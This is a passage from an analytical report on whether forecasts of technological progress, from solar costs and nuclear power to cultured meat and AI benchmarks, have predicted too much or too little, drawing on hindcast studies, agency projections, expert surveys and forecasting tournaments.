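Farmer and Lafond checked the size of the errors before looking at their shape. A model with independent yearly shocks predicted mean squared errors about half as large as the real ones, and simulations ruled out chance as the explanation. When they let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year, the predicted and observed sizes agreed well at every horizon from three to twenty years. At one and two years the real errors were still somewhat larger, but chance could explain the difference.

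The individual cost records suggest less carry-over than that. After setting aside eight records with implausible estimates, Farmer and Lafond found positive fractions in 35 of the remaining 45, with an average of 0.27. Even this may partly reflect how the data were averaged. Many of the series are yearly averages, and averaging a pure random walk over each year makes successive changes correlated even though no shock carries over. A result Holbrook Working published in 1960 implies that averaging alone would produce a fraction of about 0.27. The forecast errors are therefore larger than the persistence in the individual records would explain, and something else may also be enlarging them, such as trends that drift slowly. Farmer and Lafond say that with such short series they cannot tell whether the model is well specified.

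The carry-over of shocks from one year to the next widens the spread of errors equally in both directions, so it can't explain why errors fall more on one side. But if an analyst scales the errors as though shocks were independent, both tails look too heavy, and an ordinary persistent run of good or bad years can look exceptional.

Farmer and Lafond also used their simulated copies of the dataset to test whether the model fit the whole distribution of errors. They measured how much each copy's cumulative error curve differed from the Student t curve, using the total absolute gap, the total squared gap and the largest gap. The model passed with a carry-over of 0.63, since between 16% and 21% of the copies differed from the curve more than the real data did, depending on the measure. It failed with a carry-over of 0.25, when only 0.1% to 1.1% of the copies did.

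Passing this test is weaker evidence than it may seem because the value 0.63 was chosen to match the size of the errors in the same data, which makes a good overall fit more likely. The three measures also either add up the gaps across the whole curve or take the largest gap, which will usually be near the middle, where most of the errors are. A difference between the two far tails therefore hardly affects them. The test supports the Student t curve as a description of the errors as a whole, but it does not compare under-predictions with over-predictions.

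Unusually large yearly shocks could also have made the errors bigger than predicted. To check this, Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks, drawn from Student t distributions with three and seven degrees of freedom. These shocks raised the errors mainly at short horizons and changed the long-range errors very little, whereas the real errors were larger than predicted at long horizons too. They conclude that heavy-tailed shocks are not the main reason for the mismatch. The simulated shocks were symmetric, so the simulations did not test the effect of rare leaps in one direction only.

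The errors are also larger for technologies that improve faster. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of yearly changes in log cost is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. A ten-year forecast is therefore typically off by a factor of about 1.7 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, and by a factor of about 9 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year. If forecast errors were pooled without adjusting for this difference, the largest in both directions would come from computing hardware and DNA sequencing, because those technologies improve fastest.

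### The thirteen technologies left out

For the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, the average yearly change in cost was not significantly below zero (one-sided test, 10% level). They include crude oil, gasoline, corn, refined sugar, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Only crude oil and nuclear electricity became more expensive on average. Corn became about 2% cheaper a year over 34 years, but its price varied so much that the decline could have been chance.

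The exclusion may have removed failures, but it did not necessarily make progress look more predictable than it was. The test uses the average and volatility of all the yearly changes and ignores their order. If a technology's changes all come from the same distribution, a favourable year is as likely to fall before the forecast as after it. A favourable year before the forecast makes the estimated trend too steep, while one after it makes the outcome better than expected. These effects cancel out on average, so removing technologies because of their overall record would not push the remaining errors to either side.

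The exclusion matters when a trend has changed direction, so that the order is not random. For example, a technology's log cost might fall by 0.1 a year for ten years and then rise by 0.1 a year for ten. A ten-year forecast made at the turning point would have an error of −2, meaning that the technology ends up costing more than seven times as much as predicted. Every error in its record is either zero or an over-prediction of progress. But because its average change is zero, the technology fails the test and all those errors are excluded. The test also excludes the opposite case, a technology whose cost rises for ten years and then falls for ten, along with its large under-predictions.

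Whether the exclusion removes more over-predictions or under-predictions depends on which kind of reversal is more common, and we can't tell that from the 53 remaining technologies. Early improvement followed by disappointment may be more common, since people rarely start recording and publishing a technology's cost because it is getting worse. In that case the exclusion mainly hides over-predictions. Milder disappointments stay in the sample. If the same technology's cost had fallen for ten years and then stayed level, its average decline would still be 0.05 a year, and it would pass the test easily.

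The log cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of 0.13 a year over a 20-year record. A rule that extends the last five changes would mostly have predicted further rises, and could have erred on either side depending on whether the rises sped up or slowed down. American experts, however, kept predicting costs that were far too low. Leaving nuclear power out of a test of the rule therefore hides much less over-prediction of progress than leaving it out of a collection of published forecasts would.

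The 13 records would have added 1,645 hindcasts, 105 of them about nuclear electricity. If the existing errors were evenly split and all the added errors were over-predictions, the share of over-predictions would rise from 50% to 60%. The added records could affect the tails more, because under the Student t curve only about 50 of the 6,391 errors should lie more than four units out on each side. A single technology with a few dozen extreme errors could double the number in one tail.

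Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depend on particular technologies. They removed about half of the 53 at random, 10,000 times, and the errors still grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. This shows that no small group of the 53 drives that growth, but it can't show what the 13 technologies outside the pool would have added. A better test would select technologies at each starting date using only the data available by then. It would probably find more over-prediction, because some technologies that look promising after a few years have merely been lucky and won't keep improving as fast.

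The 66 technologies were not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and 39 of the 53 technologies they kept belong to their chemical category. The chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A year later the price of oil, the raw material for many of these products, began a steep rise. Hindcasts that ran into the mid-1970s would probably have included many over-predictions of progress.

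### Forecasting from production instead of time

Moore's law treats progress as a function of time. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936, proposed instead that every doubling of the total ever produced lowers the unit cost by the same percentage. Economists call this relationship the experience curve and often explain it as learning by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* puts the reduction for solar modules at 23% per doubling.

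The two laws could err on different sides. If production grows unexpectedly fast and drives costs down, a forecast based on time will under-predict progress, while one based on production should not. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* tests this on 51 technologies, nearly all from Farmer and Lafond's 53. The method estimates how strongly costs responded to production over the last five changes, then applies that response to the actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

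That knowledge helped very little. Wright's law usually erred in the same direction as Moore's law and by a similar amount. Its errors were only slightly smaller, and its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts.

The explanation goes back to Devendra Sahal, who pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide if accumulated production grows exponentially. For solar modules, the log of accumulated production grew by 0.318 a year, and each unit of that growth lowered the log cost by 0.38. The log cost therefore fell by 0.121 a year, which matches the trend over time. Accumulated production grows fairly smoothly even when yearly production is erratic. For primary magnesium, the yearly growth of production has a standard deviation of 0.63, but for accumulated production it is only 0.21. As long as accumulated production grows steadily, it adds almost nothing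 to a cost forecast based on the date.

So most of the misses in these data, whether the forecasts were too high or too low, come from changes in cost that surprises in production cannot explain. The 51 records contain few sudden accelerations or collapses in production, so it remains unclear what would happen in those cases. The agreement between the laws is also not independent confirmation of how the errors divide, because both tests use nearly the same technologies, leave out the same non-improving ones and extend trends from the same five-year windows.

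The earlier comparison by Nagy and colleagues tested six laws on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's law (which uses each year's production instead of the accumulated total) and two combinations. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. Goddard's did worse at short horizons. The combinations were more flexible, but that did not prevent large errors. The mix of Wright's and Goddard's laws did worse at long horizons, and the mix of Wright's and Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

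This larger collection cannot add to the count of under-predictions and over-predictions, however, because Nagy and colleagues modeled how errors grow using the absolute value of each log error. A cost at half the forecast therefore counts as the same error as a cost at double the forecast. The square root of that absolute value grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of horizon. The technologies also differed from one another about ten times as much as the laws did, so the choice of technologies probably affects a test's result more than the choice of law.

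New data would help because Farmer and Lafond's cost records end by 2015 at the latest, and their solar prices end in 2013. Their comparison of overestimates and underestimates therefore leaves out later changes in the cost of solar power, batteries and computing. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work, and INET Oxford, the institute behind much of it, published a working paper in August 2026 on how predictably technologies spread.

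## Do experts and official bodies predict too much or too little progress outside AI?

Outside AI, whether published forecasts predict too much or too little progress depends heavily on the technology. Energy agencies, academic modellers and wind experts have mostly predicted too little progress in solar and wind power. American forecasters predicted too much progress in nuclear power, and companies predicted too much in cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells.

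In energy, a surprise in deployment is weaker evidence of unexpected progress than a surprise in cost. Deployment means how much equipment people install, or how much power it generates, and a government can raise it with a subsidy without making the technology any better.

### Solar and wind deployment

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member governments, publishes projections in its *World Energy Outlook*. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, compared successive editions with what happened. In the 2006 edition, the IEA projected about 100 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2030, and in the 2014 edition it projected more than 500. The world already had about 2,800 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. That is 28 times the 2006 projection with five years still to go, an error of at least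 3.3 in natural logarithms.

Wind power also grew faster than forecast. In 2006, the IEA expected wind turbines to generate 635 terawatt-hours a year by around 2020. They reached that level in 2013.

Short-range forecasts have also been too low, but by much less. Forecasts that the research firm BloombergNEF makes in the first quarter of the year have averaged about 10% below actual solar deployment since 2011, according to the trade publication pv magazine. In October 2025 the IEA expected the world to add nearly 600 gigawatts of solar capacity that year, and the final figure was slightly over 600.

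Fast exponential growth turns a modest misjudgement of the growth rate into a very large forecast error over time. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar generation grew by an average of 44% a year over three decades. A forecaster who expected 20% a year, half the actual rate in logarithmic terms, would be only 17% too low after one year but too low by a factor of six after ten.

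Paltsev also found that the IEA kept revising its solar and wind projections upward. Its projection of wind generation in 2030 more than doubled between the 2006 and 2015 editions. Repeated upward revisions are evidence of bias even before 2030 arrives. Forecasters who use their information well should revise upward about as much as downward, because they should already have included any change they could foresee.

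The IEA did much better on total energy demand. Its 1994 projection for 2010 was off by only 10%, despite the collapse of Soviet heavy industry, China's rapid growth and the 2008 recession. A review of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, also found that the demand projections were largely accurate but that the reports greatly underestimated solar growth. Paltsev concludes that energy scenarios exaggerate how much the future will resemble the recent past. That assumption leads to small errors for world energy demand, which changes slowly, but large errors for a technology that starts near zero and doubles every two years.

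Part of the deployment error comes from politics. The IEA's central scenario in Paltsev's comparison covers policies that governments have adopted or are planning, so it doesn't anticipate later subsidies and targets. Policy and markets can also slow deployment. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency expected yearly installations to dip slightly between 2026 and 2028, partly because of a slowdown in China. If installations keep rising instead, the IEA will have predicted too little again.

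### Solar and wind costs

The largest collection of solar cost projections comes from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy system and climate together and inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

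The average projected fall of 2.6% a year would leave 77% of the original cost after ten years, while the actual fall of 15% a year would leave 20%. The average projection therefore overestimated the cost after ten years by a factor of about 3.9, a log error of 1.4. Even a projected fall of 6% a year would have overestimated it by a factor of 2.7.

These projections are far from independent, since nine teams produced all of them and they concern one technology in one decade. But the teams had an advantage over ordinary forecasters, because part of the decade was already over when they published their projections, which start in 2010.

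Unexpectedly high deployment cannot explain the whole error. If each doubling of accumulated production lowers the cost by 23%, as the experience curve for solar modules implies, cutting the cost by a factor of 3.9 requires about 37 times as much accumulated production. At 44% a year, solar generation grows by a factor of 38 in a decade, so deployment could account for the full error only if the modellers had expected almost no growth.

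Some of the error comes from limits that the modellers imposed. Many of these models set a floor below which a technology's cost can never fall, and a cap on how fast people can install it. Without such limits, a model with an experience curve can project implausible amounts of solar power, because building more lowers the cost and a lower cost leads to more building. But actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. Both kinds of limit can only slow projected progress, so if they are too strict, the models predict too little. Way and colleagues note that a forecast published in 2010, which used the experience curve without these limits, came far closer to the 2020 cost than any model or IEA projection of the time.

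The modellers call these numbers projections rather than forecasts. But governments use them to judge what climate policy will cost, so an error of this size still matters.

More recent work suggests that solar projections are slowly catching up with falling costs. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory cut its projected 2050 cost for large solar plants by more than half between the 2015 and 2024 editions of its projections, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) still describes many projections for solar power and batteries as too pessimistic. Nobody can check a projection for 2050 yet, so these are judgements about where costs are heading rather than measured errors.

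Wind experts made a similar mistake about costs. In 2015 a group of them estimated the future cost of wind power per unit of electricity over a turbine's lifetime. They gave a median estimate and a low-cost estimate, and they gave the cost only a 10% chance of falling below the low one. Between 2014 and 2019 the average cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the source, which was more than even the median expert's low-cost estimate implied. The cost of offshore wind fell by 28% to 49%, again far more than the experts had expected. Cheaper loans and materials, which the experts were told to ignore, explain only a small part of the gap.

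Extrapolating from the past would also have predicted too small a fall in onshore wind costs. Each doubling of capacity had lowered the cost of onshore wind by 10% to 20%, but between 2014 and 2019 the reduction was 35% to 46%. Offshore costs had risen in some records before 2015, so a trend line would probably have pointed upward, but the experts foresaw that this trend would change.

In 2020, 140 experts answered a new version of the survey. Their predicted costs for 2050 were about half those predicted in 2015. Yet they expected roughly the same percentage decline as the earlier group, from a lower starting point. In effect, they treated the rapid fall in costs over the previous five years as lasting, but not as a sign of a faster trend. If the faster trend continues, costs will again fall further than the experts predicted.

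The most accurate experts in the 2015 survey had predicted lower costs and given wider ranges. This may reflect skill, but after five years of rapid progress the optimists would have been more accurate even without greater skill.

### Experts against statistical models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert elicitations with hindcasts from four statistical methods, each based on Moore's law or Wright's law. An expert elicitation is a structured survey that asks specialists for a range of possible values and how likely they are. The researchers checked both kinds of forecast, made at most ten years ahead, against costs in 2019.

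CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies in the comparison: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. In five of the six, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost, so they predicted too little progress. The statistical models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' in five of the six. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

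Six technologies is a very small sample. If the forecasts for each were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate progress, independently of the others, five or more would err in the same direction 22% of the time. Diaz Anadon, one of Meng's co-authors, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the results cover a particular period and that the technologies are correlated.

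The models, like the experts, predicted too little progress. The experts' psychology had no influence on the models' formulas, so it cannot fully explain why both erred in the same direction. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and changes in markets sped up progress across the energy sector. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which cover far more technologies and decades, show no clear tendency to predict too much or too little at these horizons. The 2010s therefore look like an unusually good decade for clean energy, which forecasters could not have predicted from past data. The experts' errors were larger than the models' and still need some further explanation, such as the narrow range of outcomes the experts thought possible.

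*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with ranges so narrow that outcomes fall outside them too often. This alone doesn't show whether experts predict too much or too little progress, because a narrow range can miss in either direction. The misses would fall mostly on one side only if the ranges were also set too high or too low.

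### A projection that rules out breakthroughs

The US Energy Information Administration has published its *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982. The main projection, the reference case, assumes that current policies stay in place and no major technological breakthroughs occur. The agency says that its goal is not to forecast the future.

This premise can skew the agency's record towards under-predicting progress even if its analysts judge everything else perfectly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that halves the cost of a technology within ten years, and that without one the log errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. A forecaster who assumes no breakthrough will under-predict progress 55% of the time, which is hard to tell from an even split. But about 9% of all errors will be under-predictions larger than 0.5, while 0.6% will be over-predictions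 of that size.

A company deciding whether to build a gas terminal needs to know what will happen, whether or not that includes a breakthrough. If it relies on the reference case, it bears the consequences of the full error, even though a projection isn't strictly wrong when its premise fails.

The record of the *Annual Energy Outlook* from 1985 to 2014 includes roughly 380 projections for each of 17 quantities, such as oil production, coal prices and electricity sales, up to 21 years ahead. One way to identify extreme errors is to take the 2.5% furthest out on each side, separately for each quantity and for short, medium and long horizons. Counting these errors can show when they occurred, but not which side is more dangerous, because the method puts about the same number on each side by design.

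For ten of the 17 quantities, including coal consumption, electricity sales and the production of oil and natural gas, every extreme over-projection was for a year between 2005 and 2014. In simulations that let errors in different quantities move together, a cluster like this arose by chance less than 0.5% of the time. Extreme errors can therefore cluster in one turbulent decade, and a forecaster who had studied only the two calmer decades before it would have underestimated such errors.

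Most of these errors are weak evidence about technological progress. Americans used less energy than the agency had projected partly because of the recession that began in 2007. The errors about natural gas are more relevant. In the 1990s forecasters expected plentiful gas from offshore fields and Canada, but that gas didn't arrive, and prices rose. After 2007, drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with pressurized fluid, and gas production grew enormously. So within about ten years, forecasters went from expecting too much gas to expecting too little.

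For projections of gas production up to five years ahead, errors counted as extreme beyond 12% too high or 20% too low. In logarithms these cut-offs are 0.11 and 0.22, so the extreme errors were about twice as large when production beat the projection. The median error was only about 1%, so a general shift in the errors can't explain the difference. Assuming no breakthroughs would produce this pattern, but a single quantity with one famous breakthrough can't establish it as a rule.

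### Nuclear power, carbon capture and cultured meat

Among energy technologies, nuclear power is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much progress on cost. The American cost forecasts that Farmer and Lafond cite were too low by a factor of about three, a log error of −1.1. Way and colleagues point out that nuclear generation grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have grown recently, but its cost rose.

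Carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power plants and factories, has also disappointed. Paltsev reports that only one commercial plant was operating in 2016, far fewer than climate scenarios required. Those scenarios describe what the world would need to limit warming, so the shortfall is not strictly a forecast error. The cost of carbon capture is clearer evidence of slow progress, since according to Way and colleagues it has not declined in 50 years of commercial use by oil companies.

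Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, collected 273 public predictions about cultured meat, mostly from companies in the field and a few researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions about when the meat would be on the market had come due. Ten were correct, and the other 80 gave dates that were too early.

Dullaghan judged the predictions generously, counting cultured meat as having reached the market in December 2020, when a private club in Singapore began selling nuggets made of about 70% cultured chicken at a loss to the producer. Even so, no prediction made more than seven years ahead was correct, and many made only a year or two ahead also failed. All three predictions that had come due about cultured meat matching the price of ordinary meat were also too optimistic.

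The 80 to 0 tally is less one-sided than it looks because of how people worded the predictions. A prediction that a product will be on sale within five years is correct even if the product arrives next month, so it can fail only by being too optimistic, while a prediction that the product is at least five years away can fail only by being too pessimistic. Of the nine correct predictions that Dullaghan lists from an earlier count, three were of this second kind. So the tally shows that over-prediction was very common, but it could hardly have recorded under-predictions.

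The sample is also not random, and many predictions came from the same few companies, which were raising money. The researcher Anders Sandberg suggests, in a comment reproduced on Dullaghan's page, that pessimists are missing from such collections because people who think a technology is impossible or irrelevant seldom publish a date for it.

### Does Amara's law fit?

Amara's law holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, a policy analyst at the Stanford Research Institute and the Institute for the Future. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, an economics column from 2026, attributes the early disappointment to obstacles that engineers overlook, such as purchasing rules, licensing and habit. Later, many firms adapt to the technology in ways that add up to more than anyone foresaw. In one of its examples,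 compressed music files worked well long before anyone could legally sell them, and two decades later streaming had reorganized the whole industry.

The law predicts errors that are negative at short horizons and positive at long ones. For this to happen, a forecaster has to make two separate mistakes. Suppose he expects an immediate gain of a in the logarithm, followed by growth of g′ a year, while the true growth is g with no immediate gain. After h years,

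error = (g − g′) × h − a.

If a is 0.4, g is 0.2 and g′ is 0.1, the forecast is too optimistic for the first four years and too pessimistic afterwards. If the forecaster's only error is underestimating growth, so that a is zero, he predicts too little at every horizon.

The table arranges the human forecasts by horizon.

| Forecast | Horizon | Number | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installations, BloombergNEF | Under a year | Yearly since 2011 | Deployment | Under-predicted by about 10% on average |
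| Wind power, 2015 experts | 5 years | 2 technologies | Cost | Both under-predicted |
| Energy technologies, expert surveys | Up to 10 years | 6 technologies | Cost | 5 of 6 under-predicted |
| Solar systems, nine modelling teams | 10 years | 2,905 | Cost | All under-predicted |
| Wind generation, IEA | 14 years | 1 | Arrival date | Under-predicted, 7 years early |
| Solar capacity, IEA | 24 years | 1 | Deployment | Under-predicted, by a factor of 28 so far |
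| Cultured meat on sale | Varied | 90 | Arrival date | 80 over-predicted, 10 correct |
| American nuclear power | Varied | Several decades of forecasts | Cost | Over-predicted by a factor of about 3 |

According to Amara's law, people overestimate technological progress in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Forecasts for solar and wind power underestimated progress at every horizon, so they fit the law only in the long run. Forecasts for cultured meat overestimated short-run progress, and Sandberg calls this a case of Amara's law, but it is too early to know whether the technology will exceed today's long-range expectations. Nuclear cost forecasts also fit the law only in the short run, although forecasters had decades in which to start underestimating progress. Farmer and Lafond's mechanical forecasts lean slightly towards too much progress beyond 11 years, the opposite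 of what the law would suggest.

Amara's law is about technology's effects on society, not costs or arrival dates, and none of these records measures those effects. But the law doesn't define the short run or the long run, so almost any history can fit it, depending on where someone draws the line. Its usual examples, such as the internet and digital music, are also technologies that became important, so people who dismissed them early were bound to look wrong. Carbon capture, whose cost has not fallen in 50 years, is rarely used as an example.

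### Technology, forecaster or horizon

In these records, whether forecasts were too high or too low was more closely related to the technology than to how far ahead the forecasts were made. The same agency, using the same methods, was nearly right about total energy demand and far too low on solar power. Way and colleagues likewise find that the big energy models are more accurate for mature technologies such as fossil fuels than for solar, wind and batteries. Longer-range solar forecasts had much larger errors but were still too low.

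The categories "solar-like" and "nuclear-like" are of little use unless forecasters can tell them apart in advance. Modularity may help them do so. Factories make millions of small, nearly identical solar modules, whereas a nuclear plant is a huge construction project that engineers adapt to its site. Meng and colleagues also computed 2030 forecasts for ten technologies. The statistical models predicted lower costs than the experts did for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones. If the models are right, the experts expected too little progress from the first group and too much from the second.

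Some evidence suggests that specialists can recognize the relevant traits. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, then assigned the technology the rate of cost decline typical of those with similar ratings. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the predicted range overlapped with actual costs. However, they ran this check after the costs were known, and it included no technology whose costs rose, as nuclear power's did.

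It is harder to tell how much the forecaster matters, because different people forecast different things. Companies announce dates for products they have yet to sell, while agencies project technologies with years of data behind them. Cultured meat is a rare case in which companies and independent forecasters have made predictions about the same technology. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, from a research organization with no product to sell, reports the views of a forecasting panel in 2022 and calls the companies' public predictions systematically overoptimistic. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* summarizes two outside evaluations of that work, which argue that the panel was probably too pessimistic, partly because of a units error and the way it combined individual answers. If the evaluators are right, companies and independent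 forecasters have erred in opposite directions, but most of the panel's forecasts are for years too far off to check yet.

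## Have forecasts of AI progress been too slow or too fast?

AI has mostly improved faster on benchmarks than forecasters expected, although nearly every collection of forecasts contains exceptions. Their record on other measures, such as revenue, research output and public concern, is mixed. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will outperform people at nearly all kinds of work, because that has not happened.

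AI progress has no single measure that people have recorded in the same way for decades, as solar power has in the price of a module. Forecasters predict test scores, business figures and when AI will first perform particular tasks. Most of the forecasts that can already be checked were for only a few years ahead. Many also concern the same few language models, so one strong model can mean that several forecasts predicted too little progress.

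### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016, Katja Grace surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans and writing a best-selling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared what AI could do by 2023 with the median year by which the researchers gave each milestone an even chance. He counted six milestones that arrived early and six that were late or overdue, and saw no consistent bias. By a strict reading of his dates, eight were late or overdue, including three that arrived no more than a year late.

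But the early milestones had later forecast dates than the late ones. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026 and arrived four or five years before it. Of the nine with dates up to 2022, one was on time and the other eight were late or overdue. So the researchers were too optimistic about the near future and, at least for some tasks, too pessimistic about the next ten years. However, in 2023 a milestone dated 2026 could count as early but not yet as late, and 11 others with dates between 2024 and 2026 were still open.

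The grades also depend on judgement. In one of Alexander's tables, AI learned in 2021 to build a 3D model from a video, and in another it had not yet learned to. Graders have disagreed about StarCraft, where AI beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and about whether chatbots could write a good high school essay. Scoring the researchers' probabilities instead of their median dates gives a similar result. By one count, AI had reached ten milestones by February 2023, and the probabilities implied about nine. Multiplying or dividing every predicted waiting time by 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate.

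Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 740 researchers. This time, Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the median date and none that came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. No milestone could have counted as late, because the earliest median date, 2024, had not yet passed when he counted. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey, including a poker program's victory over a world champion in 2019, which the researchers expected in 2027.

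ChatGPT is better evidence. It came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges found that it met five new milestones the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away. These were real and large under-predictions, but because a single product met all five milestones, they are closer to one independent error than to five.

### A crowd that was right on average

Metaculus is a forecasting website whose main prediction for each question gives more weight to users with better track records. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) covers 16 resolved numerical questions whose answers clearly bore on the speed or safety of AI development. Eight resolved as faster or less safe than predicted, and eight as slower or safer. On yes-or-no questions, users had expected somewhat more developments than occurred. Overall, the analysis found weak and inconclusive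 evidence that the forecasts were too fast.

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI questions on the site, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked the forecasts by finding where each outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution. The 69 outcomes were spread evenly enough over the percentiles to be consistent with unbiased forecasts.

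That even spread combined two opposite errors. Progress on benchmarks was faster than the crowd expected, while growth in computing power and in the number of research papers was slower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, also came in slightly lower than forecast, but the difference could be due to chance. When the crowd expected too much, it was often badly wrong. If its forecasts had been well calibrated, outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile a quarter as often as between the 10th and the 50th. Instead, they fell below the 10th more often than between the two.

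Some of these measures are poor indicators of AI progress. Open Philanthropy points out that the supercomputers in one of the rankings mostly run numerical simulations, and some lack the graphics processors on which AI usually runs. How many papers are published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The over-predictions are therefore weaker evidence about AI progress than the under-predictions of benchmark scores. Nearly all of these forecasts were for dates before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

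### Four benchmarks and a one-day difference

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the forecast for 30 June 2022 was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. The forecasters had thought scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

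Progress also slightly exceeded the forecast on a test of video recognition. It fell somewhat short on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of recognizing images altered to fool the system, which measures robustness more than ability. The forecasters were therefore not too pessimistic about every part of the field.

The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too fast. This doesn't settle whether ability jumped suddenly, but it shows how much a single error can depend on the closing date.

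Bad timing does not fully explain the forecasts' errors, though. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast for 2026 from Samotsvety, a group that had forecast well in the past. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that the record score would exceed 50.3% by then, and it did so four years early. The width of the Hypermind forecasts is less reliable evidence, because the site's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range only because of this limit.

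Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares Steinhardt's own predictions, made in July 2022, with the results for June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly too much progress. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile, so he had expected somewhat too little. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, but this time the MATH result fell within their range.

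*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from this experiment that machine learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting world events, kept underestimating progress. The evidence for this improvement is thin. In the first year, Steinhardt had no formal forecasts from researchers, only his own impressions and those of people he had talked to. The second-year comparison covers only two benchmarks.

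### The mathematical olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, assembled 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to the four AI outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

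| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In all four cases AI did better than the forecasters expected, which the low probabilities alone don't show. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

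Treating the four outcomes as independent would be wrong. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the same advances in language models tend to produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. The specialists' probabilities imply a chance between 1 in 500 and 8.6%. This record therefore suggests that both groups expected too little progress, but the evidence against the specialists is much weaker.

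The superforecasters may have erred partly because they misjudged the state of AI at the time. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% on MATH in 2024. As Steinhardt notes, they had failed to anticipate the new record of 50.3%, which appeared at about the time their answers were due. Their second-round forecasts were much higher.

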